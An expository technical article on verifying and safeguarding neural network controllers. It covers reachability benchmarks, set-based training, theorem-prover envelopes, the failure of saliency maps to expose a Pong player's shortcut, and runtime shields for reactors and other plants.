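The error in a real tool also depends on the width of the set. If a neuron's input ranges from −w to w, a common pair of linear bounds leaves an error of up to w/4 on either side of their midline. Doubling the range doubles the error, and with wider ranges, more neurons have possible inputs on both sides of the bend in their activation function. An enclosure that starts to widen can therefore grow uncontrollably within a few steps.

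Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) explain in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* that some early tools merged the many pieces of a network's output set into one simple shape, which often added large errors. Their method instead uses more flexible sets with curved boundaries. Polynomials in shared variables describe these sets and preserve how the commands depend on the states.

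The other remedy is to split the starting set, as some verifiers split a network's inputs, and follow each piece around the loop separately.

### Cruise control, from start to proof

ARCH-COMP is a yearly contest for tools that verify dynamical systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round for plants with neural controllers, in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks on the same server. CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN, which won the contest for networks alone, by combining its bounds with a model of the plant. The organisers publish the results without ranking the tools.

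The networks are much smaller than some of the image networks in VNN-COMP. None has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers.

In the cruise control benchmark, a car follows another that suddenly brakes. The model gives each car a position, a speed and an acceleration. The acceleration lags behind the commanded value, covering about 63% of the difference in half a second, and air drag slows both cars slightly. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons. It receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car in front and the difference in speed, and it issues a new acceleration command every 0.1 seconds.

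At the start, the front car is 79 to 100 metres ahead and travels at 32 to 32.2 metres per second, while the following car travels at 30 to 30.2. The front car then receives a command to decelerate at 2 m/s². For the next five seconds, the distance must satisfy

distance ≥ 10 + 1.4 × own speed

At 30 metres per second the required distance is 52 metres.

All four tools proved this. CORA took 3.2 seconds, CROWN-Reach 2.9, JuliaReach 0.5 and immrax 0.1. immrax solved a slightly different problem, in which the network updates its command continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds.

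The specification is easy to meet, however. By the equations of motion, a car that ignored the front car's braking and held its speed would still be about 67 metres behind it after five seconds, and would break the rule less than two seconds later if the front car kept braking. The contest result is therefore weak evidence that this controller brakes well, and it does not cover what happens after five seconds.

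Whether a controller meets its specification can depend on how often it updates its command. In another benchmark, a single pendulum must reach a given range of angles within half a second and stay there until one second has passed. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that it does so when the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. With continuous updates, immrax found a run of the same network in which the pendulum arrives late. An engineer who proves a controller safe at one update rate has to repeat the proof before changing that rate.

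### Collision avoidance in the loop

VerticalCAS is related to ACAS Xu but advises pilots to climb or descend rather than turn. It has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. Once a second, the network for the previous advisory scores nine possible advisories based on the intruder's relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate and the time until the two aircraft meet horizontally.

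Unlike the earlier ACAS Xu properties, the benchmark includes how the aircraft moves after each advisory. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below an aircraft descending towards it. Their vertical separation must stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds.

The pilot adds uncertainty because most advisories allow a choice of three accelerations, which gives up to 59,049 possible sequences over ten seconds. The tools used two simplified versions of the problem. In one, the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and in the other, the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

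| Initial descent, feet per second | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

CORA and CROWN-Reach gave the same eight answers, each in less than half a second. JuliaReach tested only the middle acceleration and gave the same results. At 22.5 feet per second, the outcome depends on how firmly the pilot follows the advice. Even the "worst" version does not strictly cover every pilot, because a different acceleration early on could lead to different advice later.

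The violations at the two fastest descents are not evidence of bad advice, because no controller could satisfy the specification from every starting state. The strongest acceleration in the model is a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. If the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and immediately pulls up that hard, its vertical separation still falls below 100 feet, to 99.5, after two seconds. The aircraft are also still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally, so a vertical separation below 100 feet is not yet a near collision.

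### Two networks of the same size

The navigation benchmark tests whether a small network is enough to make verification easy. A simulated robot starts near the point (3, 3) and has six seconds to reach a square around (0, 0) without touching an obstacle between them. It receives a new command every 0.2 seconds. The organisers supplied two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and a total of 4,610 parameters. They trained one by standard reinforcement learning and the other by a method that takes verification into account.

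| Tool | Standard training | Training for verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 seconds | 22 seconds |
| JuliaReach | Not proved | 7.6 seconds |
| immrax (continuous updates) | No result listed | 33 seconds |

CORA was about 180 times faster on the second network than on the first, which it could verify only by repeatedly splitting the starting set. CROWN-Reach split the set into 640 pieces for the first network and 25 for the second.

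Parameter count alone therefore does not determine how hard a controller is to verify. In another benchmark, CORA took 8 seconds to verify a 500-neuron controller for a robot with nearly the same equations of motion. That robot's starting region was smaller, which also makes verification easier.

The gap in CORA's times may overstate the general benefit, because researchers at the Technical University of Munich developed both CORA and the training method, and the two use similar enclosures. But the second network was also easier to verify with CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, which come from other groups and work differently.

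### Training for a tighter enclosure

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes one state at a time through the network, whereas set-based training passes a whole neighbourhood of states:

1. Surround the current state with a box that contains every state within a distance ε in each variable. Wendl and colleagues use ε = 0.1.
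2. Pass the box through the network with straight-line limits, which gives an enclosure of all the commands the network could issue for states in the box.
3. Send the command at the centre of the enclosure to the plant, and record the reward as usual.
4. Adjust the weights to increase the expected reward and shrink the enclosure.

In the cheaper of two versions, the controller's training maximises

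Q(s, c) − (η/ε) × Σ ln(dᵢ)

Q(s, c) is a second network's estimate of the total reward after giving the central command c in state s. dᵢ is the width of the enclosure for the i-th command, and η sets how much width matters. Wendl and colleagues set η to 0.1, so halving one width counts as much as gaining ln 2, or about 0.69, in expected reward.

For a controller u = −kx, a box of ±0.1 around the state produces commands spanning a width of 0.2k, so reducing k from 5 to 1 cuts the width from 1 to 0.2. The penalty therefore favours controllers whose commands change little when the state changes slightly. It also favours weights for which the straight-line limits are accurate, because loose limits widen the enclosure too.

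Gentle controllers can do worse than ordinary ones when there is little or no disturbance. When the task was to bring a drone to a set altitude, the version of the method that needs less computation produced the most robust controller, but the drone flew to the target more slowly. A controller still has to respond to errors, so the penalty cannot shrink its responses indefinitely without harming its performance.

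Wendl and colleagues ran their own navigation test, with a second layer of 32 neurons instead of 64, and got times similar to those in the contest. They also tried NNV, a tool not entered in 2026, which failed to verify the standard network but verified the set-trained one in 32 minutes. Across the tasks, set-trained controllers remained verifiable under disturbances up to nine times larger.

A more common way to make a network robust is to train it against individual disturbances chosen to do harm. In these experiments, networks trained this way resisted the kind of attack used in training, but their provable worst case was no better than after standard training. A proof has to cover every point in the box, not just the individual points that attacks test.

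Set-based training took nearly twice as long as standard training on the navigation task, 4.4 seconds per ten rounds instead of 2.4. On Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, it took almost eight times as long. Set-based training guarantees nothing by itself, so the trained network still needs a proof.

*Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) introduced the idea outside control, for ordinary prediction networks. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) extends it to barrier certificates, training and verifying the certificate at the same time.

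### Where the tools still fail

According to Wendl and colleagues, no tool can compute reachable sets for the walking robots from the early simulation benchmarks. The difficulty lies in the robots' dynamics, so a linear policy with about a hundred gains, though short enough to print on a page, would face the same obstacle as a deep network.

Some of the contest's much simpler plants also remain out of reach. In the docking benchmark, one spacecraft approaches another for 40 seconds and must obey a speed limit that falls as it gets closer:

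speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

Simulated runs look safe, but no tool has proved safety for the full starting set. CORA's enclosure grew too large to be useful, and JuliaReach succeeded only after halving the range of starting velocities. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit's curved boundary, which tools handle less easily than straight ones. The starting set also leaves little margin. In its tightest corner, the spacecraft is 99 metres away and can already be moving at 0.396 metres per second, where the limit is 0.403.

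The cart-pole is hard to verify because its controller issues a command every 0.02 seconds, so the enclosure has to pass through the network 500 times over ten seconds, compared with 30 times in the navigation task. The specification requires the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity to be within 0.001 of zero between the eighth and tenth seconds. CORA was the only tool to prove it. It took 227 seconds and had to shrink the starting range of each of the four state variables to 40% of its original width, which left 2.6% of the original volume.

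Verification results for the quadrotor, a drone with 12 state variables, depended heavily on the tool. Its controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and has to bring the drone to a given altitude within five seconds. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 3,466 seconds. JuliaReach could handle only a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six variables, or a trillionth of the volume. An engineer who had tried only JuliaReach might have concluded that the network was too complex to verify.

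The tools also showed that some controllers violate their specifications, including one for a simplified airplane and one for a double pendulum with a motor at each joint, unlike the contest machine, which has only one motor. The double pendulum benchmark has a "less robust" and a "more robust" controller, and the "more robust" one failed. The comparison is not quite fair, because that controller also has to keep the pendulum within tighter limits. JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds to find the violation and almost 14 minutes to prove the other controller correct.

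Progress over the past year was slight. *ARCH-COMP25 category report* (Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous round, which had the same 12 benchmarks and five tools. In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues found essentially the same proved, violated and unresolved cases. The main improvement was in speed, after JuliaReach's developers rewrote some of its libraries. JuliaReach's double pendulum proof, for example, had taken 40 minutes in 2025.

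### A proof with no time limit

Every proof in the contest covers a fixed time of at most 40 seconds, but a cruise controller has to be safe for the whole journey. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) uses a method that does not depend on the length of the trip. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. It checks each step of a mathematical proof.

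The method separates the physics from the network:

1. Write down a control envelope, which is a rule stating which commands are acceptable in each state.
2. Prove that the plant stays safe forever under any controller that obeys the envelope.
3. Check that the network obeys the envelope in every state the proof covers.

The last step concerns single commands, so the tool never has to pass an enclosure around the loop and no error builds up. Barrier certificates have the same advantage.

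For a car behind another on a single lane, the envelope comes from stopping distances. Braking is enough to avoid a crash if

x_own + v_own²/(2b) + L < x_front + v_front²/(2B)

where x and v are the positions and speeds, L is the length of a car, b is the weakest braking the following car can count on, and B is the strongest braking the front car can manage. In an invented case, both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with b = 5 m/s², B = 9 m/s² and L = 5 metres. The following car needs 90 metres to stop and the front car 50, so their positions must differ by more than 45 metres. If the following car may coast for half a second before its next decision, it needs another 15 metres. The envelope therefore permits coasting only when the difference exceeds 60 metres.

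Prebet and colleagues proved that a car obeying this envelope never hits the one in front, and proved a matching rule for a car being followed. The proof makes several assumptions:

- There is one lane, and neither car reverses or exceeds a known top speed.
- The controlled car makes a decision at least once every T seconds.
- Its brakes and engine always deliver at least a known minimum, and the other car never exceeds a known maximum.
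- The cars start in a state from which a crash is still avoidable.

The car may react at irregular intervals, and its braking may vary within the limits. An engineer can read the envelope and judge these assumptions without understanding the network.

However, the proof is about the envelope, and neither of the two networks that Prebet and colleagues trained stayed within it. A 3.6-hour search of the first network found 14,917 regions of states in which it could output an unsafe command. The car it controlled crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulated runs in which the front car braked hard. Replacing the network's unsafe commands with safe ones reduced the number of crashes to zero.

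The second network was smaller, with two layers of 16 neurons, and its training included many more emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 runs with a braking front car, which by the usual calculation rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%. The search still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started from them produced 8,713 crashes. In 40 of these cases even full braking led to a crash, which is impossible according to the proof. Prebet and colleagues traced this to the simulator's time steps, which were too coarse. With finer steps those false crashes disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

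Networks can pass such a check. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduced the method and used it to prove some vertical collision avoidance scenarios safe for unlimited time and to list the unsafe regions in others. The method needs an envelope that someone has already proved safe, which is easier to find for cars and aircraft than for a plant that nobody has studied.

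The guarantee also depends on each command having the effect specified in the model. In the simulator's original setup for the car, "brake" only lowered the target speed by one step, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would speed up to 15. Prebet and colleagues had to change the simulator's settings and train new networks before their proof applied.

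## What explanations revealed about a neural Pong player

A verification tool can list states in which a network breaks a stated rule, but the list does not show which measurements the network relies on. Post-hoc explanations are meant to identify those measurements, and the Atari game Pong is a well-documented case in which they failed to do so. Pong is not safety-critical, but researchers found a fault in its neural players that good scores had hidden, and a vehicle's controller could have the same kind of fault. For example, a cruise controller might learn to respond to the brake lights of the car in front instead of the distance to it, and drive well until it followed a car with broken brake lights.

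In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to hit a ball past each other. The first to 21 points wins, and the score is points won minus points lost, so it runs from −21 to 21.

### How a saliency map is made

A saliency map is a copy of the controller's input image in which brighter areas had more influence on its command. One common way to make one is by perturbation:

1. Run the network on the image and record the score it gives each command.
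2. Blur a small region of the image and run the network again.
3. Colour that region according to how much the scores changed.
4. Repeat for every region.

In an invented example, a Pong network gives "up" a score of 2.0, "down" 1.0 and "stay" 0.5. Blurring the ball changes the scores to 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9. The squared changes add up to 1.44 + 0.01 + 0.16 = 1.61, so the ball is bright on the map. Blurring the points display changes only the first score, to 1.9, a squared change of 0.01, so the display stays dark.

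Other methods cover a whole object with the background colour, or calculate how sensitive the scores are to each pixel. All of them show where the influential pixels are, but not how the network uses them. Blurring also produces images that never occur in the game, and the network may respond to these differently than it does in normal play.

### Testing the maps by changing the game

In the classic test of these maps, *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) first collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used them. Every claim assumed that the bright areas showed what the player was focusing on, and 40 also explained the player's behaviour. Only three came with any further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that a player had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

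Atrey and her co-authors then tested three claims of their own, using versions of Atari games that let them move objects. If a map is bright at an object because the network has learned what the object is, the bright area should move with the object.

The best-known claim concerned Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Networks often open a gap in the wall, and the map is bright there, which suggests that they have learned to aim at gaps. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the wall sideways. The map was dimmer at the gap when the gap was on the left and brighter when it was on the right, so the brightness depended partly on the gap's position.

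In the maps for Amidar, a maze game, the points display was often as bright as the player's figure. The experimenters froze the display, reset it at intervals, filled it with random numbers, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes altered how much reward the player earned, usually because it died early. The brightness of the display still followed almost the same course as before, so similar maps accompanied quite different behaviour.

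The third claim, based on the experimenters' impressions from watching the maps, was that enemies in Amidar grow brighter on the maps as they approach the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between brightness and distance, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot explain behaviour on their own. Their results show that a natural reading of a map can be wrong, and that looking at more maps may not reveal the mistake. Because they tested only one training method on two games, the results do not show how often maps are misleading.

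### How the Pong fault came to light

The fault in Pong came to light through a different kind of player, one with a concept bottleneck. This design forces all the information that reaches the decision through quantities with names that people understand. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call their players SCoBots. A SCoBot chooses a command in three steps:

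1. It lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as type, position and size.
2. It calculates relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects, using functions that people supplied.
3. It picks a command from these numbers with a decision tree.

The tree is a copy of a small network, made with VIPER after the network had learned to play. Each of its decisions is easy to follow. In a skiing game, for instance, one SCoBot steered right because the horizontal distance to the left flag was more than 15 pixels, which is a sensible reason.

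The Pong tree moved its paddle according to the vertical distance to the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues then looked at how the opponent moves and found that the game makes it follow the ball's height with a slight delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide. A player could therefore win by following the opponent, and this would not be apparent from its score.

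The tree belonged to a separate player that had learned the same game, not to the networks that play Pong from the screen, so reading it showed only that the shortcut existed. To find out whether the screen-based networks also used the shortcut, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the networks and the SCoBots dropped to about the level of random play.

Saliency maps of the screen-based networks highlighted both paddles and the ball, as someone would expect of a player that understood the game. The opponent's paddle did influence the commands, as the maps indicated, but they did not show that the player could not return the ball without it.

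### Correcting the fault

Deleting the opponent from the SCoBot's list of objects fixed the problem, because the player then had to learn from the ball. In ordinary play it scored 17.5, compared with 17.2 before the change and 16.4 for a screen-based network, and it could also play against the invisible opponent. An engineer cannot remove the opponent so easily from a network that reads the whole screen, because the opponent is not a separate input.

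Delfosse and colleagues also tried an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. Players trained this way did not rely on the opponent either.

But rewards can introduce new faults. In the skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward to encourage the player to pass between the flags, and it learned to stop between them and collect the reward. They had to add a reward for speed to get it moving again. They found this fault by watching the player, which would be dangerous with a real vehicle.

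### An opponent that stands still

Hiding the opponent is an imperfect test, because a network may fail simply because the picture looks unfamiliar. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) showed that a change in appearance alone can lower a network's score. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, making all the cars the same colour cut a network's score from 31.4 to 24.6.

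HackAtari, a set of altered Atari games, offers a better test for Pong. It overwrites the opponent's position in the game's memory so that the opponent stands still from the moment it hits the ball until the player hits it back. The screen looks normal, but while the ball approaches the player, the opponent's paddle no longer shows where the ball is heading. If the player relies on the ball, its play should hardly change.

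A network trained on ordinary Pong with PPO scored 16.0 in the ordinary game and −12.6 when the opponent stayed still. A network trained on the altered game from the start scored 18.1 in it, so the altered game is not too hard. These results are good evidence that the first network depended on how the opponent moved. The second network may have found another shortcut, so the results do not show that it learned to follow the ball.

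Later tests with HackAtari covered six training methods and 17 games. On Pong, five of the six methods produced networks that scored between 5 and 20 in the ordinary game and between −13 and −18 against the still opponent. The table compares one of these five with the exception, IMPALA, and some other players.

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, sees the screen | 18 | −15 |
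| IMPALA, sees the screen | 9 | 6 |
| PPO, sees a separate layer for each type of object | 19 | 17 |
| PPO, receives a list of objects and positions | 19 | −20 |
| People | −15 | −12 |
| Random commands | −21 | −21 |

The fault is evidently common but not inevitable. The player that received a list of objects did worst, even though its inputs were the easiest to read. Named inputs let an engineer find and remove a shortcut, but they do not stop the player from learning it.

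The people in the table were much weaker players than the networks, but the change did not hurt them. Each of the 160 volunteers played one game in its original form and then in an altered form that was usually easier. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because everyone played the altered version last. But the contrast with the networks was sometimes extreme, as in the climbing game Kangaroo. When the experimenters removed every danger from it, people's average score rose from 460 to 2,431, while the PPO network's fell from 13,525 to zero.

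### Other kinds of explanation

Saulières sorts explanation methods for reinforcement learning by what they explain, which may be one command, a stretch of behaviour or the whole policy. Three of them would have differed in their chances of exposing the Pong fault, as these invented examples show:

- Reward decomposition splits the return that the player expects from each command into its sources. If moving up is worth 0.3 for points won and −0.1 for points lost, while moving down is worth 0.4 and −0.6, the player moves up to avoid losing the point. This does not show whether those expectations come from the ball or the opponent.
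- A behaviour summary is a small selection of recorded moments, such as the ones where the choice of command mattered most. In ordinary Pong, every clip would show the ball and the opponent moving together, so the fault would stay hidden.
- A counterfactual explanation finds a change to the input that would change the command. "The player would have moved down if the opponent's paddle had been ten pixels lower, with the ball in the same place" points straight to the fault.

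Saulières notes that counterfactual methods are under-represented in reinforcement learning. Like blurring, they can also create situations that the network has rarely encountered, because the ball and the opponent almost always move together and a counterfactual may move only one of them.

Shapley values, another popular method, can go wrong in exactly this situation. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the "players" are the inputs, and each gets credit for how much it changes the command, averaged over the orders in which the inputs could become known. With two inputs, the credit for the ball is

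½ × [v(ball) − v(nothing)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(opponent)]

where v is the command to expect when only the inputs in brackets are known. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, fill in the unknown inputs with values that tend to occur alongside the known ones.

Suppose a network ignores the ball and sends its paddle to the opponent's height, which is 10 pixels above the middle of the screen. If neither the ball's height nor the opponent's is known, the expected command is 0. If the opponent's height is known, the command is 10, whether or not the ball's height is also known. If only the ball's height is known, the expected command is about 10, because the two heights are closely related. The ball's credit is then ½ × (10 − 0) + ½ × (10 − 10) ≈ 5, about half of the total, although the network does not use the ball.

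Treating the inputs as independent would avoid this error and attribute nothing to the ball. But it would require running the network on combinations of positions that almost never occur in the game, where a real network's output may mean little.

### Do explanations help people catch faults?

An incomplete explanation could still help an engineer, so the practical question is whether people with an explanation predict failures better than people without one. The experiments with human readers mostly don't measure this.

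Qian and Zhao used Shapley values to build readable copies of networks that play Ms. Pac-Man. They grouped the values from 1,000 games into nine clusters, one for each command, and located a boundary point between each pair of clusters, 36 in all. They then ran the network at each point and fitted decision trees and regression formulas to the commands it produced. As in the Ms. Pac-Man study described earlier, participants worked out a command from one of the copies and rated their trust in the players after watching clips.

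Qian and Zhao conclude that the copies substantially improve people's understanding. The first task tests prediction, but only of one command at a time and with the rule in front of the reader. The copies also rely, again, on unnamed features of the image.

Trust ratings would not have exposed the Pong fault, because someone who watched clips of the faulty network would have seen it win nearly every game. A better experiment would show the clips to two groups, give only one group an explanation, and ask both how the network would do against an opponent that stands still. A helpful explanation should lower trust in the faulty network but not in a sound one.

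### Debugging and safety claims

Defenders of post-hoc explanations point out that engineers need some way to debug networks that no readable controller can match. SCoBots did at least as well as screen-based networks on most of the nine games in their first tests, but later results were less favourable. They scored 21 on Breakout, compared with 391 for a PPO network that saw the screen, and 2,230 on the shooting game River Raid, compared with 16,186 for the network. Delfosse and colleagues say that SCoBots' lists of objects cannot yet represent a maze.

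A concept bottleneck does not remove every opaque part either. The SCoBots got their object positions from the game's memory, whereas a vehicle would have to find objects in camera images, probably with a neural network. Delfosse and colleagues simulated a poorer detector by hiding 5% of the objects and adding errors of about three pixels to the positions. With these errors, players that used a network in place of the tree learned about as well as before on every game except Kangaroo. This result is encouraging for performance, but an engineer would still need some way to examine the detector.

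The critics object, as Rudin did to explaining black boxes, that an explanation can misdescribe the controller without any sign of the error, so a safety claim cannot rest on it. The Pong maps support this objection, because anyone who had approved the player based on them would have approved one that failed as soon as its opponent behaved differently.

An unfaithful map does less harm in debugging, because a false lead wastes only the time it takes to test it. If the map highlights the points display in Amidar, that is a good reason to change the display and see whether the player fails. A failure is evidence whether or not the map was faithful. A reassuring map is more dangerous than an alarming one because it gives nobody a reason to run the test.

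Tests like these cover only the changes that someone thinks to make. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues thought of hiding the opponent because they had read the tree, but they also had to find the tree's reliance on the opponent suspicious and work out how the opponent moved before they knew what to test.

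## Guarding a complex controller with a simple one: a reactor study and runtime shields

Tests and explanations can both miss a fault, so some engineers leave the network as it is and limit the damage it can do. They add a runtime guard that checks each command and overrides any that could lead to an unsafe state. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes as pairing a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verifiable backup. In principle, the main controller can then be as large and opaque as its designers like.

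### When to switch

A guard that waits until an accident is imminent may leave the backup too little time to prevent it. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) explain in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that the switch should depend on a recoverable set, R. This is a set of safe states that the plant never leaves while the backup acts, like the set that the oven's barrier certificate defines. The guard lets a command through only if it leads to a state in R, and otherwise the backup acts. A plant that starts in R therefore stays there whatever the main controller does.

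In an invented example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 60 metres from a stationary obstacle. The backup controller brakes at 5 m/s², so from speed v it needs v²/10 metres to stop, and R contains every state in which the obstacle is further away than that. The guard makes a decision every half second, and a faulty network keeps commanding an acceleration of 2 m/s².

| Network's command | Speed it would lead to | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Guard |
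|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 m/s | 49.75 m | 44.1 m | Allows it |
| Second | 22 m/s | 39 m | 48.4 m | Overrides it |

The backup brakes from 21 metres per second and the car stops 5.65 metres short of the obstacle. A guard that only checked for a collision in a two-second simulation of the network would have allowed the second command, because the car would have covered 46 of the 49.75 metres. If the backup had then started braking half a second later, the car would have hit the obstacle at nearly 10 metres per second. Miller and colleagues point out that a longer forecast does not solve this in general, because in some plants an unsafe state becomes unavoidable long before the plant reaches it.

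### Imitating a reactor's controller

Most nuclear plants were designed to run at constant power, but grids increasingly need them to follow demand. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026) trains a network to do this in a simulated pressurised water reactor. The network decides when to inject boron, which absorbs neutrons and slows the reaction, and when to dilute it. Two of the paper's three authors work at the reactor company Framatome.

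The safety limit concerns how evenly the core produces power along its length. The simulator divides the core into six layers and calculates

axial offset = (power of layers 1–3 − power of layers 4–6) / total power

The offset must always stay within five percentage points of a reference value. With a reference of zero, a 52–48 split between the two halves is acceptable (an offset of 4%), but a 53–47 split is not (6%).

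The expert was a model predictive controller that planned 30 minutes ahead. The network learned to copy the expert's plans from about 80,000 examples, taken from 260 simulated 48-hour runs, plus 100 runs collected with DAgger.

The network has 52 inputs. Fourteen describe slow variables, such as the concentrations of boron and xenon, and eight describe fast ones, such as the power of each reactor layer. The other 30 describe outside conditions known in advance, such as power demand. Beja-Battais and colleagues gave each group its own small network, which summarises that group's inputs in a few numbers, whereas an ordinary network mixes all the inputs in its first layer. A final network calculates the commands from the resulting 64 numbers.

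They tested each design on 1,000 simulated 48-hour runs:

| Controller | Cost relative to expert | Runs within the limit | Computing time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1.00 | 100% | 348.3 s |
| Ordinary network | 1.12 | 94.1% | 20.4 s |
| Larger ordinary network | 1.15 | 92.2% | 20.5 s |
| Separated network | 1.08 | 97.8% | 20.5 s |
| Separated network, decorrelated | 1.07 | 95.3% | 20.5 s |

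The networks were about 17 times faster than the expert. Simulating the reactor took up most of their 20 seconds, so the speedup in computing the control actions alone is larger. But the expert already ran about 500 times faster than real time on one processor core, so the extra speed probably matters most on weaker hardware, or when the controller is part of a larger program for managing the grid.

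The decorrelated network, which was trained with an extra penalty for summary numbers that duplicated one another, copied the expert's commands most accurately. But it broke the limit in 47 runs, compared with 22 for the plain separated network. Even 22 is far too many for a reactor. In one failure, demand suddenly switched from rising to falling, and the network let the offset drop below −5%.

Separating the groups also made the network's sensitivities easier to interpret. Beja-Battais and colleagues calculated how strongly each input affected each of the 64 internal numbers, and how strongly those affected the command. Influence was diffuse in the ordinary network, but a few variables stood out in the separated one, mainly the boron concentration and the fast variables. This fits the physics, because the command changes the boron directly, and the cost and the limit depend on the fast variables.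 The clearer pattern is partly a result of the design, since each internal number can depend on only one group. The sensitivities are also averages, so they would not show how the network responds to a rare, sudden drop in demand.

Beja-Battais and colleagues advise against running the network alone and recommend adding a form of safety filter, which corrects unsafe commands. Their filter gives the network's plan to the expert's optimiser as a starting guess, and the optimiser enforces the limit and issues the final command. With this filter, every run of the separated network stayed within the limit and the cost matched the expert's, but computing time fell by only 18%, to 285.7 seconds, instead of by 94%.

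Unlike in Simplex, the slow, trusted controller makes every decision here, and the network only saves it some work by supplying starting guesses. With the larger ordinary network supplying them, four runs in 1,000 still broke the limit. The optimiser stops after 30 attempts to improve its plan, so a poor starting guess may have left it without a valid plan.

All of these results come from a simulator of a single plant, and the same random generator produced the training and test runs. The code is proprietary, so outside researchers cannot easily check the results.

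### Shields made of a few lines of code

The reactor's filter is itself a complex program. A programmatic shield is a much smaller guard, which other software writes and at least partly verifies. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, produce one as follows:

1. Choose a simple form for the backup, usually a linear rule with unknown gains.
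2. Use random search, as in the walking-robot experiments, to make the rule imitate the network while heavily penalising unsafe states.
3. Look for a barrier certificate that proves the rule safe from every starting state.
4. If there is none, halve the range of starting states and try again, adding more rules until together they cover the full range.

During operation, the shield uses a model of the plant to predict the state that the network's command will produce. If that state is outside the region that the certificate covers, the shield issues the rule's command instead.

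One example is a pendulum with limits suited to a Segway, which must not lean more than 30 degrees. Without the shield, the network broke the limits in 41 of 1,000 runs. The shield prevented all 41 failures by overriding 414 of the five million commands.

Zhu and colleagues tested shields on 15 simulated plants. Without shields, the networks failed on eight plants, and the shields prevented every failure. The shields added 2% to 10% to the running time on every plant except an oscillator, where the shield intervened 93,703 times and added 21%. The guarded networks also settled faster than the backup programs alone, which is a good reason to keep the networks. On the cart-pole, for example, they took 681 steps instead of 1,913.

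Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, made the shields simpler still. For a quadcopter, the backup rule is

safe command = −0.48 × angle − 1.29 × angular velocity

If the network's command differs from the safe command by more than 0.59, the shield issues the safe command instead. At an angle of 0.1 and an angular velocity of 0.2, the safe command is −0.306, so the shield would allow −0.5 but replace 0.4.

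On eight simulated plants, the networks alone failed in an average of 79 runs per 1,000. Both kinds of shield prevented all of these failures, but the newer ones cost less:

| Average per plant | 2019 shields | 2024 shields |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions in 1,000 runs | 473 | 313 |
| Added running time | 2.76 s | 1.28 s |
| Added memory | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB |

Shi and colleagues say their shields always keep the plants safe, but their proof covers only the linear rule acting alone on a linear model of the plant. They chose the threshold, 0.59 here, by searching for a value that worked well in simulation. Nothing proves that a command 0.5 away from the safe one is also safe. The 2019 shields are slower but check each predicted state against a region proven safe.

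With random thresholds, the guarded networks failed in 117 runs per 1,000, more often than the unguarded networks. Switching between a proven controller and an imperfect one can therefore be worse than using the imperfect one alone if the threshold is poorly chosen.

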